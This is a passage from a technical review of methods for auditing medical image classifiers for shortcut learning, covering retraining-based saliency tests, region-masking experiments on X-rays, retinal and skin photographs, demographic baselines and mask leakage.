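Recursive ROAR takes as many training runs as the ordinary version, but they must be done in sequence, and the auditor has to compute maps for the whole dataset at every level of removal. It also tests the classifier under audit less directly, since each new map describes a different network. Madsen and colleagues accept that the method evaluates how well a type of map suits an architecture, not whether it is faithful to one particular model. Auditors can probably best use it to search a dataset for backup shortcuts before anyone trains the final classifier.

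### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Keep-and-retrain, shown in the right-hand column of the ImageNet table, removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead and trains the network on only the top-ranked ones. If the map is good, accuracy stays high. Duplicated information no longer makes a good map score badly, because the network needs only one copy. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) adds that the test directly measures how well a map ranks the most informative places, whereas ROAR may not reveal a mistake in that ranking until at least half of the salient pixels are gone.

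Retraining on only the kept pixels has a weakness: a classifier can do well on ImageNet even with a random tenth of the pixels, because scattered pixels form a coarse version of the whole photograph. On an X-ray, it would make sense to keep whole patches instead, so that a random selection is less likely to preserve the outline of every organ.

Cai and colleagues also propose a faster version that keeps the top-ranked pixels, freezes the existing network and retrains only its last layer, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual number of passes through them, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the audited classifier. If the frozen layers barely respond to the border pattern, the new last layer can get little information from it once the marker is removed.

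The paper's main evidence for the test is that it ranks Integrated Gradients above simpler methods on the small datasets, as theory predicts. This is partly circular, since the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did no better than a random order, which the paper attributes to how Integrated Gradients computes its scores.

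### EVAL-X and the chest X-ray test

ROAR trains its networks on images masked according to the saliency map, so a network can learn to infer the diagnosis from the mask itself. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with EVAL-X, a single evaluator network trained on images in which each patch is randomly hidden with 50% probability. Each saliency map is then scored by how well the evaluator predicts the diagnosis from the patches that the map selects.

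Their chest X-ray experiment is the closest thing to ROAR on medical images. They took 5,600 X-rays from the NIH collection, 2,776 labelled with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and the rest normal. They used 5,000 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. A network given whole X-rays had an AUROC of 0.887.

Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first selects up to ten patches and the second makes the diagnosis from those patches alone. This pair reached an AUROC of 0.848. When EVAL-X made the diagnosis from the same patches, the AUROC was 0.581 and accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, close to guessing. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the first network had made the diagnosis itself and passed it on through its choice of patches, which would mean that the pair's score overstated how much evidence the patches contained. On handwritten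 digits, L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel, compared with 11.4% for EVAL-X from the same pixel.

The drop on X-rays may overstate the problem. If an X-ray consists of about 200 patches and each is removed with probability one half, nearly every training image has between 80 and 120 patches left. EVAL-X was therefore trained on almost no images with only ten, and some of its errors may come from the same distribution shift that retraining is meant to prevent. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate networks trained on each subset of features, but an auditor should repeat that check with as few patches as the map selects.

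In a separate check, two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the patches each method selected showed enough to diagnose cardiomegaly. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent the choice of patches from encoding the diagnosis, came first with 1.08.

### Fine-tuning the existing classifier on random masks

Training an evaluator from scratch still produces a different model from the classifier being tested. Fine-tuning the existing classifier briefly on randomly masked images, then running an ordinary deletion test on it, takes less compute and stays closer to the original. One round of fine-tuning is enough to test every saliency map.

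Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, make sure that the test never removes more than the fine-tuning did. If the fine-tuning masks covered up to a share β of an image's N patches, and a map marks s patches as important, the test removes a random fraction of those s patches equal to

α = min(α₀, βN/s)

where α₀ is the fraction the auditor would like to remove. Suppose an X-ray has 200 patches, β is 10%, the map marks 60 patches and the auditor wants to remove half of them. The limit is 20 patches, so α is one third. The auditor removes 20 of the 60 at random, repeats this with other random choices and averages the results.

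Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on a saliency method whose maps they had degraded with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct ranking of the maps in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than existing tests did on images, text and time series. The limit on removal is also F-Fidelity's main restriction, because a β of 10% rules out deleting a whole lung.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove only one patch at a time. They fine-tune the classifier on images, half of which have one random patch missing. For each test image, they then delete each patch in turn, record how far the logit drops and calculate the rank correlation between these drops and the patches' saliency.

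Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs with missing patches, which took about seven hours. Its accuracy on whole ImageNet photographs rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. When they deleted the most damaging patch from each photograph, accuracy was 41.94% before fine-tuning and 53.97% after it. Training on images with gaps therefore removes some of the accuracy loss that a missing patch causes in an ordinary network.

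Deleting single patches can't reveal a duplicated shortcut if the classifier can manage with either copy. The auditor has to delete both together.

Fine-tuning can also change what the classifier relies on. If random masks often hide the marker, the network may learn to use the border pattern as a backup, and the auditor may then conclude that the original classifier could do without the marker. Unchanged accuracy on whole images doesn't rule this out, because either cue gives the right answer there. Smaller masks make the network less likely to learn a backup. The auditor can also check for this change by deleting the suspected marker from the images and comparing how far the output falls in the original and fine-tuned classifiers.

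If the developer trains the classifier on randomly masked images before releasing it, the auditor can run deletion tests without retraining the model and thereby altering it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with a language model and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. A hospital could ask for this training when it commissions a classifier, but not after the vendor has delivered it.

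### ROAR on medical data

Few researchers have used ROAR on medical images, and there seem to be no published results for lung nodules on CT, retinal photographs or histology slides. One likely reason is the amount of computation that retraining requires. Medical datasets are also small and often unbalanced, which makes retrained networks less stable than they are on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

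The most detailed results come from text. Madsen and colleagues ran recursive ROAR on two sets of hospital records, one for diabetes and one for anaemia, with an average length of more than 2,200 words or word fragments. They summarise each curve as

RACU = (area between the random curve and the map's curve) / (area between the random curve and the score with everything removed)

A value of 0% means the map is no better than a random order, and 100% means performance collapses immediately. With a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in sequence, attention weights scored 66.5% on diabetes but only 7.6% on anaemia. Integrated Gradients scored 11.4% and 4.9% respectively. A map that works for one diagnosis may therefore be nearly useless for another, even with the same architecture and similar records. Duplicated information also affected the results, since the gradient method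 beat the random order on the diabetes records only in the recursive version.

*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to recordings of brain activity from autistic and typically developing participants. It averaged the feature-importance maps within each group for each facial emotion, rather than ranking features separately for each recording. It then removed features in the averaged order and compared the result with random removal. An average map is less noisy than an individual one, but it can't show which features mattered for a particular patient. If the choice of features to remove depends on the emotion being classified, the network can learn to identify the emotion from which features are missing.

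Medical researchers more often use anatomy to choose which region to remove. *Comparison of retinal regions-of-interest imaged by OCT* (2023), for example, trained networks to recognise a form of macular degeneration from scans reduced to particular layers of the retina. This method needs no saliency maps and only one set of training runs per region, so it takes far less computation than ROAR. It can show which layers contain information about the disease, but not which of them a classifier trained on whole scans would use.

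## Removing the lungs, the lesion or the optic disc

In a region test, the auditor deletes the anatomy where the disease should be visible and checks whether a network can still tell diseased patients from healthy ones. If it can, something outside that anatomy predicts the diagnosis. The test gives one AUROC per diagnosis, which the auditor can compare with the 0.5 expected from guessing. The steps are:

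1. Outline the region of interest in every image, by hand or with a segmentation model.
2. Make two masked copies of each image, one without the region and one with only the region.
3. Run the existing classifier on both copies of the test images and calculate the AUROC for each diagnosis.
4. Train a new network of the same design on each kind of masked image, and test it on images masked in the same way.
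5. Train and test one more network on blank images. It should score 0.5, and any other result points to an error in the code.

Steps 3 and 4 support different conclusions:

| Test | AUROC well above 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, region removed | Its output depends partly on something outside the region | It relies on the region, or the masks disrupted it |
| Existing classifier, region only | It can use the region | It relies on the surroundings, or the masks disrupted it |
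| New network, region removed | The dataset has information about the diagnosis outside the region | The network found no such information |
| New network, region only | The region has information about the diagnosis | The network found none there |

Small test sets can produce AUROCs some way from 0.5 by chance. With n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy patients, the AUROC of a guessing network varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

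√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

For 50 diseased and 250 healthy patients this is 0.045, so anything between 0.41 and 0.59 is compatible with guessing.

When the region is small, the existing classifier should also be tested with a control mask of the same size. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a way to place one on 452 X-rays where radiologists had drawn a box around a finding. The control box goes at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest, and moves up, down or sideways if it would overlap the real one. The test measures how much more often the model's answer changes when the real box is masked than when the control box is masked. The lungs have no equivalent control because no other part of a chest X-ray is as large.

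### Pneumonia datasets with the lungs removed in steps

In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) removed progressively more of the lungs from chest X-rays and trained a network on each version. The holes first covered only the core of each lung, then grew until they filled its whole outline. The X-rays showed pneumonia patients and controls and came from three public collections: 9,110 from the Spanish collection PadChest, which the paper calls BIMCV, 26,684 from the RSNA competition dataset, and 5,870 from Stanford's CheXpert.

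At the last step, the AUROC was still about 0.88 on BIMCV, 0.79 on RSNA and 0.74 on CheXpert. It would have fallen to 0.5 if the lungs alone held information about pneumonia. All the BIMCV X-rays were taken from back to front, the usual view for a patient who can stand, so a mixture of views can't explain the highest figure. Rectangular masks gave much the same result on BIMCV as masks that followed the outline of the lungs.

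Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues also started from the lungs alone and added a widening margin of background. The AUROC rose steadily on BIMCV and somewhat less on RSNA, where poor lung outlines may account for part of the variation. It stayed level on CheXpert, although the background there was clearly informative, since networks reached 0.74 without the lungs. Adding background improves the score only if it contains information that the lungs don't, and on CheXpert the same information seems to be spread across the whole image. An auditor who ran only this half of the test would therefore have missed that the CheXpert background was informative.

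Merging datasets to balance diagnoses can make the problem worse. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues added 3,886 pneumonia X-rays from RSNA to CheXpert so that half the images were positive. Removing the lungs from the combined images barely affected performance. About 80% of the positive images came from RSNA and all the controls came from CheXpert, so a classifier that identified only the source dataset would have an AUROC of 0.90.

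Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network can recognise an X-ray's source without the lungs. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels, painted a black square 300 pixels wide over the centre, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUROC was between 0.928 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. Most COVID-19 studies at the time took all their COVID-19 images from one of the four, so a network could make the diagnosis by recognising that collection.

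With the centre still blacked out, they then trained networks to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, and took the negative test images from the third. The AUROC was 0.62 or 0.68 for two of the collections. For the third, which consists of children's X-rays, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they divided the COVID-19 images. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to give the children higher COVID-19 outputs than the patients who had the disease. This is much easier to explain if the network had learned what the training collections looked like and treated anything unfamiliar as COVID-19 than if it had found signs of the disease around the edge of the film.

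### PadChest with five kinds of mask

These two studies trained new networks on the masked images, so their results describe the datasets. Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on whole X-rays on masked ones. They made five versions of each of 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest: the whole image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangular box around the lungs, the lungs alone, and the box alone. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five. The diagnoses were pneumonia, pneumothorax, atelectasis, cardiomegaly and effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.

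The box removes much more than the lungs, including the heart, and leaves little except the shoulders, neck, upper abdomen and edges of the film. Networks trained and tested on what remained still had AUROCs of at least 0.74, with the lowest for pneumonia. For effusion, networks trained and tested on the same version of the images had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for each version.

The networks trained on whole X-rays did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, they scored near or below 0.5 for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. Their scores rose considerably when the rectangular box was visible instead of the exact lung outline.

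The good scores without the lungs are more informative than the poor scores with the lungs alone. An image of two lungs on a black background looks very different from a normal X-ray, and it also changes the networks' internal features more. The similarity between the features of masked and whole images, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with the lungs alone. The poor scores with the lungs alone may therefore come largely from distribution shift, so they are weak evidence that the networks ignore the lungs. Disruption from a mask is a less likely explanation for the good scores without the lungs, because it usually pushes the AUROC towards 0.5 and can't rank patients correctly unless the mask itself carries information about the diagnosis.

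Sourget and colleagues also tested all the networks on 22,004 X-rays from the NIH collection in the United States, expecting that shortcuts learned from Spanish X-rays would not work on them. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on PadChest images with | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
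| Only the box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Only the lungs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The lungs removed | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| The box removed | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The last two rows fit that expectation, but the NIH images in this test were whole, which made them unfamiliar both to networks trained without the lungs and to networks trained on the lungs alone. The two groups did about equally badly. Masking the NIH images in the same way as the training images would have removed this problem. The first row is more useful to a hospital, because even the networks trained on whole X-rays performed poorly at the new site.

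### Glaucoma with the optic disc removed

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and clinicians look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 retinal photographs. Networks trained and tested on the same version of the images scored 0.68 on whole photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a box around the disc removed. This is roughly the pattern an auditor would hope for, although a further check showed that the size of the disc mask affected the output. A network that scores only 0.68 on whole photographs may also be too weak to detect a faint signal elsewhere in the eye.

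Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, used ten times as many photographs, 13,551 from a Belgian glaucoma clinic, and got a very different result. They covered the disc with black circles of up to 60% of the image's width and trained new networks for each size. The AUROC fell from 0.94 on whole photographs to 0.88 with a 30% circle, which hides the disc, and only to 0.87 with a 60% circle. On masked images, the network trained on whole photographs had an AUROC at most 0.03 below that of the retrained networks. So the photographs contained information about glaucoma outside the disc, and the original network could use it.

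This information was also useful on images from a different hospital. On 1,200 photographs from a public competition, the AUROC was 0.87 for whole images and 0.80 with the 60% circle. For this test, the researchers masked the photographs in the same way as the training images, so the comparison is sound.

In a second task, the networks estimated how much of the disc's height the hollow at its centre takes up. This hollow grows as glaucoma progresses. With the 60% circle, a retrained network explained 37% of the variation between photographs and the original network explained 17%. With a 20% circle, the original network explained none of it. Lost evidence can't account for the worse result with the smaller circle, which hid less of the eye. The smaller circle probably distorted the network's estimates, perhaps because a dark disc-sized shape looks like part of the anatomy being measured.

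### Skin photographs with the lesion removed

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the signs that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma one after another. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, which removes its colours and patterns. A black rectangle over the lesion then removed its border, and a larger one, big enough to cover about 70% of the photograph, removed its size. They trained new networks on every version, using 2,594 photographs from ISIC, a large public archive, and tested them on ISIC and on 872 photographs from a teaching atlas. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, give the AUROCs:

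| Photographs | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Networks trained on blank images scored 0.50, as expected. Bissoto and colleagues stress that even with the largest rectangle, the networks outperformed 157 German dermatologists, whose AUROC in another study was 0.67. The comparison is rough because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 photographs with a different mix of lesions. Removing the lesion made little difference for the atlas lesions that are hardest to diagnose, which is more informative. The networks may never have learned to read those lesions.

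The follow-up study also ran the opposite test, replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training photographs. The AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the atlas. The lesion alone was therefore more informative than the surrounding skin alone. These figures can't be converted into percentages of reliance, such as "80% lesion and 20% background", because the two areas share information. On ISIC, the AUROC was 0.315 above chance with the lesion alone and at least 0.211 above chance with the surroundings alone, which add up to more than the 0.363 for the whole photograph.

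With the largest rectangle, the networks scored no lower on the atlas than on ISIC. Networks relying on a mark specific to one clinic's camera would probably have done worse on the atlas. Bissoto and colleagues suspect both collections have the same bias, but the skin around a lesion may also hold legitimate clues, such as sun damage or the patient's age. They labelled seven kinds of visible artefact by hand, including rulers, ink marks and dark corners, and found that each correlated only modestly with malignancy. They think subtle differences in equipment or procedure are a more likely cause.

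### Disease outside the outline

A high AUROC without the region shows that predictive information exists elsewhere in the image, but some of that information may be signs of disease rather than a shortcut. A mask that covers only the lungs leaves the heart in view, so a sound classifier should still score well for cardiomegaly. Effusion collects around the lungs and may fall outside a tight outline. Glaucoma thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads across the retina from the disc, and the saliency maps in the Belgian study shifted to the areas above and below the disc, where this layer is thickest. Hemelings and colleagues take this as a sign that their networks had detected damage too subtle for a person to see in a photograph.

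Disease can also remain visible because the segmentation model missed it. Consolidated lung is white, like the chest wall, so a model that identifies lungs by their darkness may leave the pneumonia outside its outline. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues warn that outlines are more likely to fail in patients with pneumonia because their lung borders are less distinct. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, guarded against this by training their segmentation model on a collection of 33,920 X-rays that included COVID-19 and other pneumonia. An auditor should at least inspect the lung outlines for the sickest patients.

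Loosening the mask deals with both problems. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a good method for chest X-rays. It draws a single outline around both lungs and the heart, extends it a little below the lungs and then widens it by 2.5% of the image size. On three public collections, this area contained an average of 96% to 99% of the disease that radiologists had marked. If a network still performs well after the auditor removes the whole area, visible disease in the chest is unlikely to explain its performance.

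Sourget and colleagues widened their masks in steps and, at each step, tested the networks trained on whole X-rays. For most diagnoses, the largest drop in performance came only when the mask covered most of the image. The AUROC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image. Much of the useful information was therefore in areas far from the lungs where pneumonia isn't visible.

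A drop in score after widening the mask is harder to interpret, because the area around the lungs and heart contains most chest drains and pacemakers as well as signs of disease. Suppose a pneumothorax network scores 0.85 with the lungs removed and 0.60 with the wider area removed. The network may have relied on air at the edge of the lung or on a drain passing between the ribs, and the auditor has to remove the drain separately to find out which.

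Tight masks cause the opposite problem when the auditor keeps only the lungs. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on 10,486 NIH X-rays, using whole images, the lungs with a narrow margin and the lungs with a wide one. For ResNet-50, the average AUROC over five findings was 0.794 on whole images, 0.786 with the narrow margin and 0.792 with the wide one. With the narrow margin, AUROC fell most for pneumonia, from 0.711 to 0.694, but stayed at 0.724 for nodules, which lie within the lungs. Miao and colleagues conclude that narrow margins cut off useful context near the pleura and the hila, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy on lungs-only images because the mask has removed medically useful context.

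They divided the X-rays into training and test sets by image, so the same patient could appear in both. This overlap matters even more when the lungs are removed, because ribs, collarbones and old surgical hardware can still identify a person, and a network might recognise a patient from training and repeat the diagnosis. Region tests should therefore split the data by patient.

### Baselines from patient records

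The body outside the removed region also gives clues to the patient's age and sex. Bones change with age, the outline of the chest differs between men and women, and many diseases are more common in some of these groups than in others. A network that estimates a patient's age from the shoulders can therefore score above chance (0.5) without detecting any disease or any mark from the scanner.

To measure how much this could help, Sourget and colleagues used logistic regression to predict each PadChest diagnosis from the patient's year of birth, sex and the X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed from back to front or front to back). The AUROC was 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. Every image network beat this model when tested on the kind of image the network had trained on. The pneumonia network's AUROC of 0.74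 without the lungs' box should therefore be compared with 0.60 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, which is a less impressive margin.

Auditors should test the projection in a separate baseline. Front-to-back X-rays usually come from patients too ill to stand, so the projection predicts disease even though it is a feature of how staff took the image. If age and sex alone score 0.55 and adding the projection raises this to 0.60, the increase comes from a possible shortcut.

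A logistic regression can also underestimate how predictive these facts are, because it models risk as rising or falling steadily with age, while pneumonia is common among both small children and the very old. A more flexible model, or one that groups age into bands, gives a fairer comparison.

Age could account for a large part of the AUROC of 0.87 that the networks achieved without the optic disc in the Belgian glaucoma data, since networks can predict age from retinal photographs. Glaucoma was present in none of the images from patients under 20, 3% of those from patients aged 20 to 39, 44% at ages 40 to 59, 71% at 60 to 79 and 82% at 80 or over. Ranking the images by these age bands alone gives an AUROC of about 0.78, and exact ages would probably do a little better. Hemelings and colleagues argue that the networks could have used age only to a limited degree because they performed better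 than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma, but a correlation and an AUROC are on different scales. The study establishes that glaucoma is predictable from outside the disc, but showing that the networks detect nerve damage there would require comparing patients of the same age.

This comparison requires no new training. The auditor can calculate the AUROC using only pairs of diseased and healthy patients who have the same sex and projection and whose ages differ by less than, say, five years. Suppose a network given images without the lungs scores 0.74 over all pairs. If it scores 0.52 over the matched pairs, age, sex and projection explain nearly all of its performance above chance. If it scores 0.70, they explain little, and the auditor should look for devices, text and scanner noise, or for patient traits missing from the records, such as weight.

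### Asking a clinician to read the masked images

A clinician can check whether any recognisable sign of disease survived the masking. Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident with five years of experience 75 X-rays, three for each combination of diagnosis and mask. The images with the lungs or the box removed included 35 instances of the five conditions. The resident found two of them, both in images where the mask followed the lungs' outline. One of the two was an enlarged heart that was still in full view.

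With the box removed, the resident found nothing, while the networks still scored 0.74 or more. For pneumonia, the networks also beat the patient-record baseline by 0.14, and much of the useful information lay far from the lungs. Together, these results make a shortcut the most likely explanation for a good part of the PadChest performance, but they don't show what the shortcut is. The researchers also used SHAP, which hides segments of an image to estimate how much each contributes to the prediction. In one patient with cardiomegaly, it highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. In an image without the lungs, it highlighted the edges of the film, and the researchers could see no reason why the network would use them.

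The resident's score of two out of 35 is weaker evidence than it looks. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 19%. The resident also had to name the conditions, whereas a network can score above chance on AUROC if its outputs tend to be even slightly higher for images with a condition than for those without it. A network that is barely better than guessing can therefore look superior to a reader who sensibly declines to guess. Finally, the resident didn't know the projection and found some of the unmasked X-rays hard to read without it.

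An auditor can make the comparison fairer by asking several clinicians to rate the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100 on both masked and whole images. The clinicians should also have the patient's age and sex and the image's projection. Their ratings give an AUROC that can be compared with the network's on the same images. A high AUROC on the masked images would show that the mask had left real signs of disease visible. An AUROC near 0.5 would rule out the signs clinicians know, but not a change as faint as the thinning of nerve fibres in a retinal photograph.

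## When the shape of the mask gives away the diagnosis

If the size, shape or position of the masked region differs between diseased and healthy patients, a network can make the diagnosis from the mask instead of the remaining pixels. This error is known as mask leakage.

Rong and colleagues give a simple example. A network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good saliency map marks the object. An auditor blacks out the marked pixels in every image and trains a new network on the altered images. The new network can still classify every image correctly, because the black patch is where the object was. ROAR would therefore score the map very poorly, even though it marked exactly the right pixels.

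The outline of the lungs can also reveal the diagnosis. In a pleural effusion, fluid collects at the bottom of the chest and looks white on an X-ray, so a segmentation model that follows the dark, air-filled lung leaves out the lower corner. An enlarged heart shifts the inner edge of the left lung's outline outward. If the auditor blacks out everything except the lungs, the heart disappears, but the gap between the lungs still shows how wide it was. Radiologists diagnose an enlarged heart largely by comparing its width with that of the chest, and a network could estimate both from the outlines.

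Lesion masks give away the diagnosis completely if only the diseased images have them. If an auditor blacks out the tumour in every diseased scan, leaves the healthy scans whole and retrains the network, it only has to detect a black patch. The healthy scans therefore need masks too, with the same range of sizes and positions.

Leakage is mainly a problem for networks trained on masked images, because a classifier trained on whole images hasn't learned to link mask shapes to diagnoses. But it may still classify a blacked-out region with the outline of an enlarged heart as an enlarged heart.

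### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues describe the leak using mutual information. I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A vertical bar means "given", so I(A; B | D) is what B adds about A for someone who already knows D. If x′ is the masked image, C the class and M the mask, then

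I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side is all the information about the diagnosis in the masked image, which limits how well a retrained network can do. The terms on the right are:

- I(C; x′ | M), the feature information, which is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. This is what the auditor wants to measure.
- I(C; M), the mask information, which is what the mask reveals about the diagnosis on its own.
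- I(C; M | x′), the mitigator, which is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the masked image.

The total information that the mask and the masked image give about C is the same whichever we count first. Counting the mask first gives I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M), and counting the masked image first gives I(x′; C) + I(C; M | x′). Setting these equal and rearranging gives the identity.

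If all removed pixels are set to one value that real pixels never take, anyone can read the mask off the masked image. Knowing the mask then adds no information about the class C, so the mitigator, I(C; M | x′), is zero and the mask information counts in full.

In the left-or-right example, the feature information is 0 bits, the mask information is 1 bit and the mitigator is 0 bits, so the masked image still contains the whole answer. If the replacement matched the background perfectly, the mask would be invisible in the masked image. The mitigator would then be 1 bit, cancelling the mask information, and the network could do no better than chance.

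Real leaks are usually partial. Suppose half the patients have an effusion, and the blacked-out area has a clipped corner in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. The mask information is only 0.28 bits, but a network that uses only the clipped corner has an AUROC of 0.80. An auditor who hasn't noticed the clipped corners could easily attribute that score to a scanner mark outside the lungs.

Two remedies follow from the equation. The auditor can use masks that don't differ between the classes, which makes the mask information zero, or hide the mask so well that the mitigator cancels the mask information. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD's noisy interpolation to do the second. They tested it by training a small network to classify pixels as original or filled in. The network made almost no mistakes with a flat fill and many more with interpolation. Interpolating across a whole lung would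 leave a smooth patch that such a network could probably detect, so tests that delete large regions usually need masks that don't differ between the classes.

### A classifier that sees only masks

To measure how much masks reveal in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on binary masks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten categories. The masks showed which pixels a saliency method had ranked highest, and the network received no pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

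The maps may still have been good. A map that traces the outline of a horse marks the horse correctly, but it can score poorly on ROAR. Deleting the marked pixels leaves the outline visible, and that may be enough for the retrained network to recognise the horse and keep its accuracy high.

The leak was large enough to reverse a ranking. Rong and colleagues compared four variants of Integrated Gradients by removing the most relevant pixels and retraining. The variant with the revealing masks ranked last when they filled the removed pixels with a flat value and first when they used interpolation.

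A mask can reveal the class even when it doesn't resemble the object. Jethani and colleagues prove that a network that selects pixels can encode the class in the position of a single pixel, provided that the image determines the class and has at least as many pixels as there are classes. For example, the network could select the first pixel for every healthy patient and the second for every diseased one.

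### Outlines of the optic disc and the lungs

Sourget and colleagues masked their images with boxes as well as exact outlines, partly to remove information about shape. On the Chákṣu photographs, their glaucoma networks had an AUROC of 0.78 when given only the disc, cut out along its outline, and 0.64 when given a box around it. The box contains the whole disc and some retina, so it should have been about as useful if only the disc's pixels were informative. The outline may have helped by making the disc's size and shape obvious, although the difference could also be partly chance because the networks were trained on such a small dataset.

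The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, unlike the share of the disc taken up by the hollow at its centre. To test whether the networks used disc size, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks of either the healthy or the glaucoma images and left the other group's masks unchanged. Enlarging one group's masks by the smallest step they tried raised the AUROC of the network trained on the disc alone to 1.0, and it stayed there at every larger step. The AUROC of the network trained with the disc removed rose as the glaucoma masks grew, then fell once the masks were very large.

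The same network scored only 0.78 with the original masks, so the experiment is strong evidence that changing the mask can change the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the network had been using disc size. Enlarging a mask that shows only the disc also uncovers a ring of retina that the network never saw in training, and it may have reacted to the ring.

The auditor can rank the photographs by the area of their original disc masks and calculate the AUROC of that ranking. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, disc area alone can't explain the network's score of 0.78.

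Sourget and colleagues also point out that disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it may do worse for groups with few patients in the training data. A heatmap would not reveal this problem, because it would highlight the disc whether the network used the disc's size or the hollow at its centre.

Lung disease can cause the segmentation model to produce a distorted mask, so Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues repeated their BIMCV test with rectangles the size of the lungs. The AUROC did not change significantly.

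This is good evidence that the high score on BIMCV did not depend on the outline, since a network trained without it did as well. It doesn't show that the outlines contained no information, because each network was trained on its own kind of mask, and one could have used the outline while the other used something in the background. The researchers ran this check only on BIMCV, although the RSNA X-rays were harder to segment and so more likely to have misleading outlines.

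### Brain outlines after skull-stripping

Many analyses of brain MRI begin with skull-stripping, in which software finds the brain and turns everything around it black, including the skull and scalp. This mask creates a sharp outline along the surface of the brain, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same network architecture on the scans with and without the skull. They also made versions in which points brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black, which keeps shapes but removes the contrast between grey and white matter. The table gives the average accuracies, with each threshold as a percentage of the typical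 brightness of white matter.

| Version of the scan | With the skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The networks classified skull-stripped scans almost as well in black and white as in grey, so they needed little more than shape. At the lowest threshold, skull-stripping raised accuracy by 15.6 percentage points. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on brain contours introduced by skull-stripping, and call this a shortcut.

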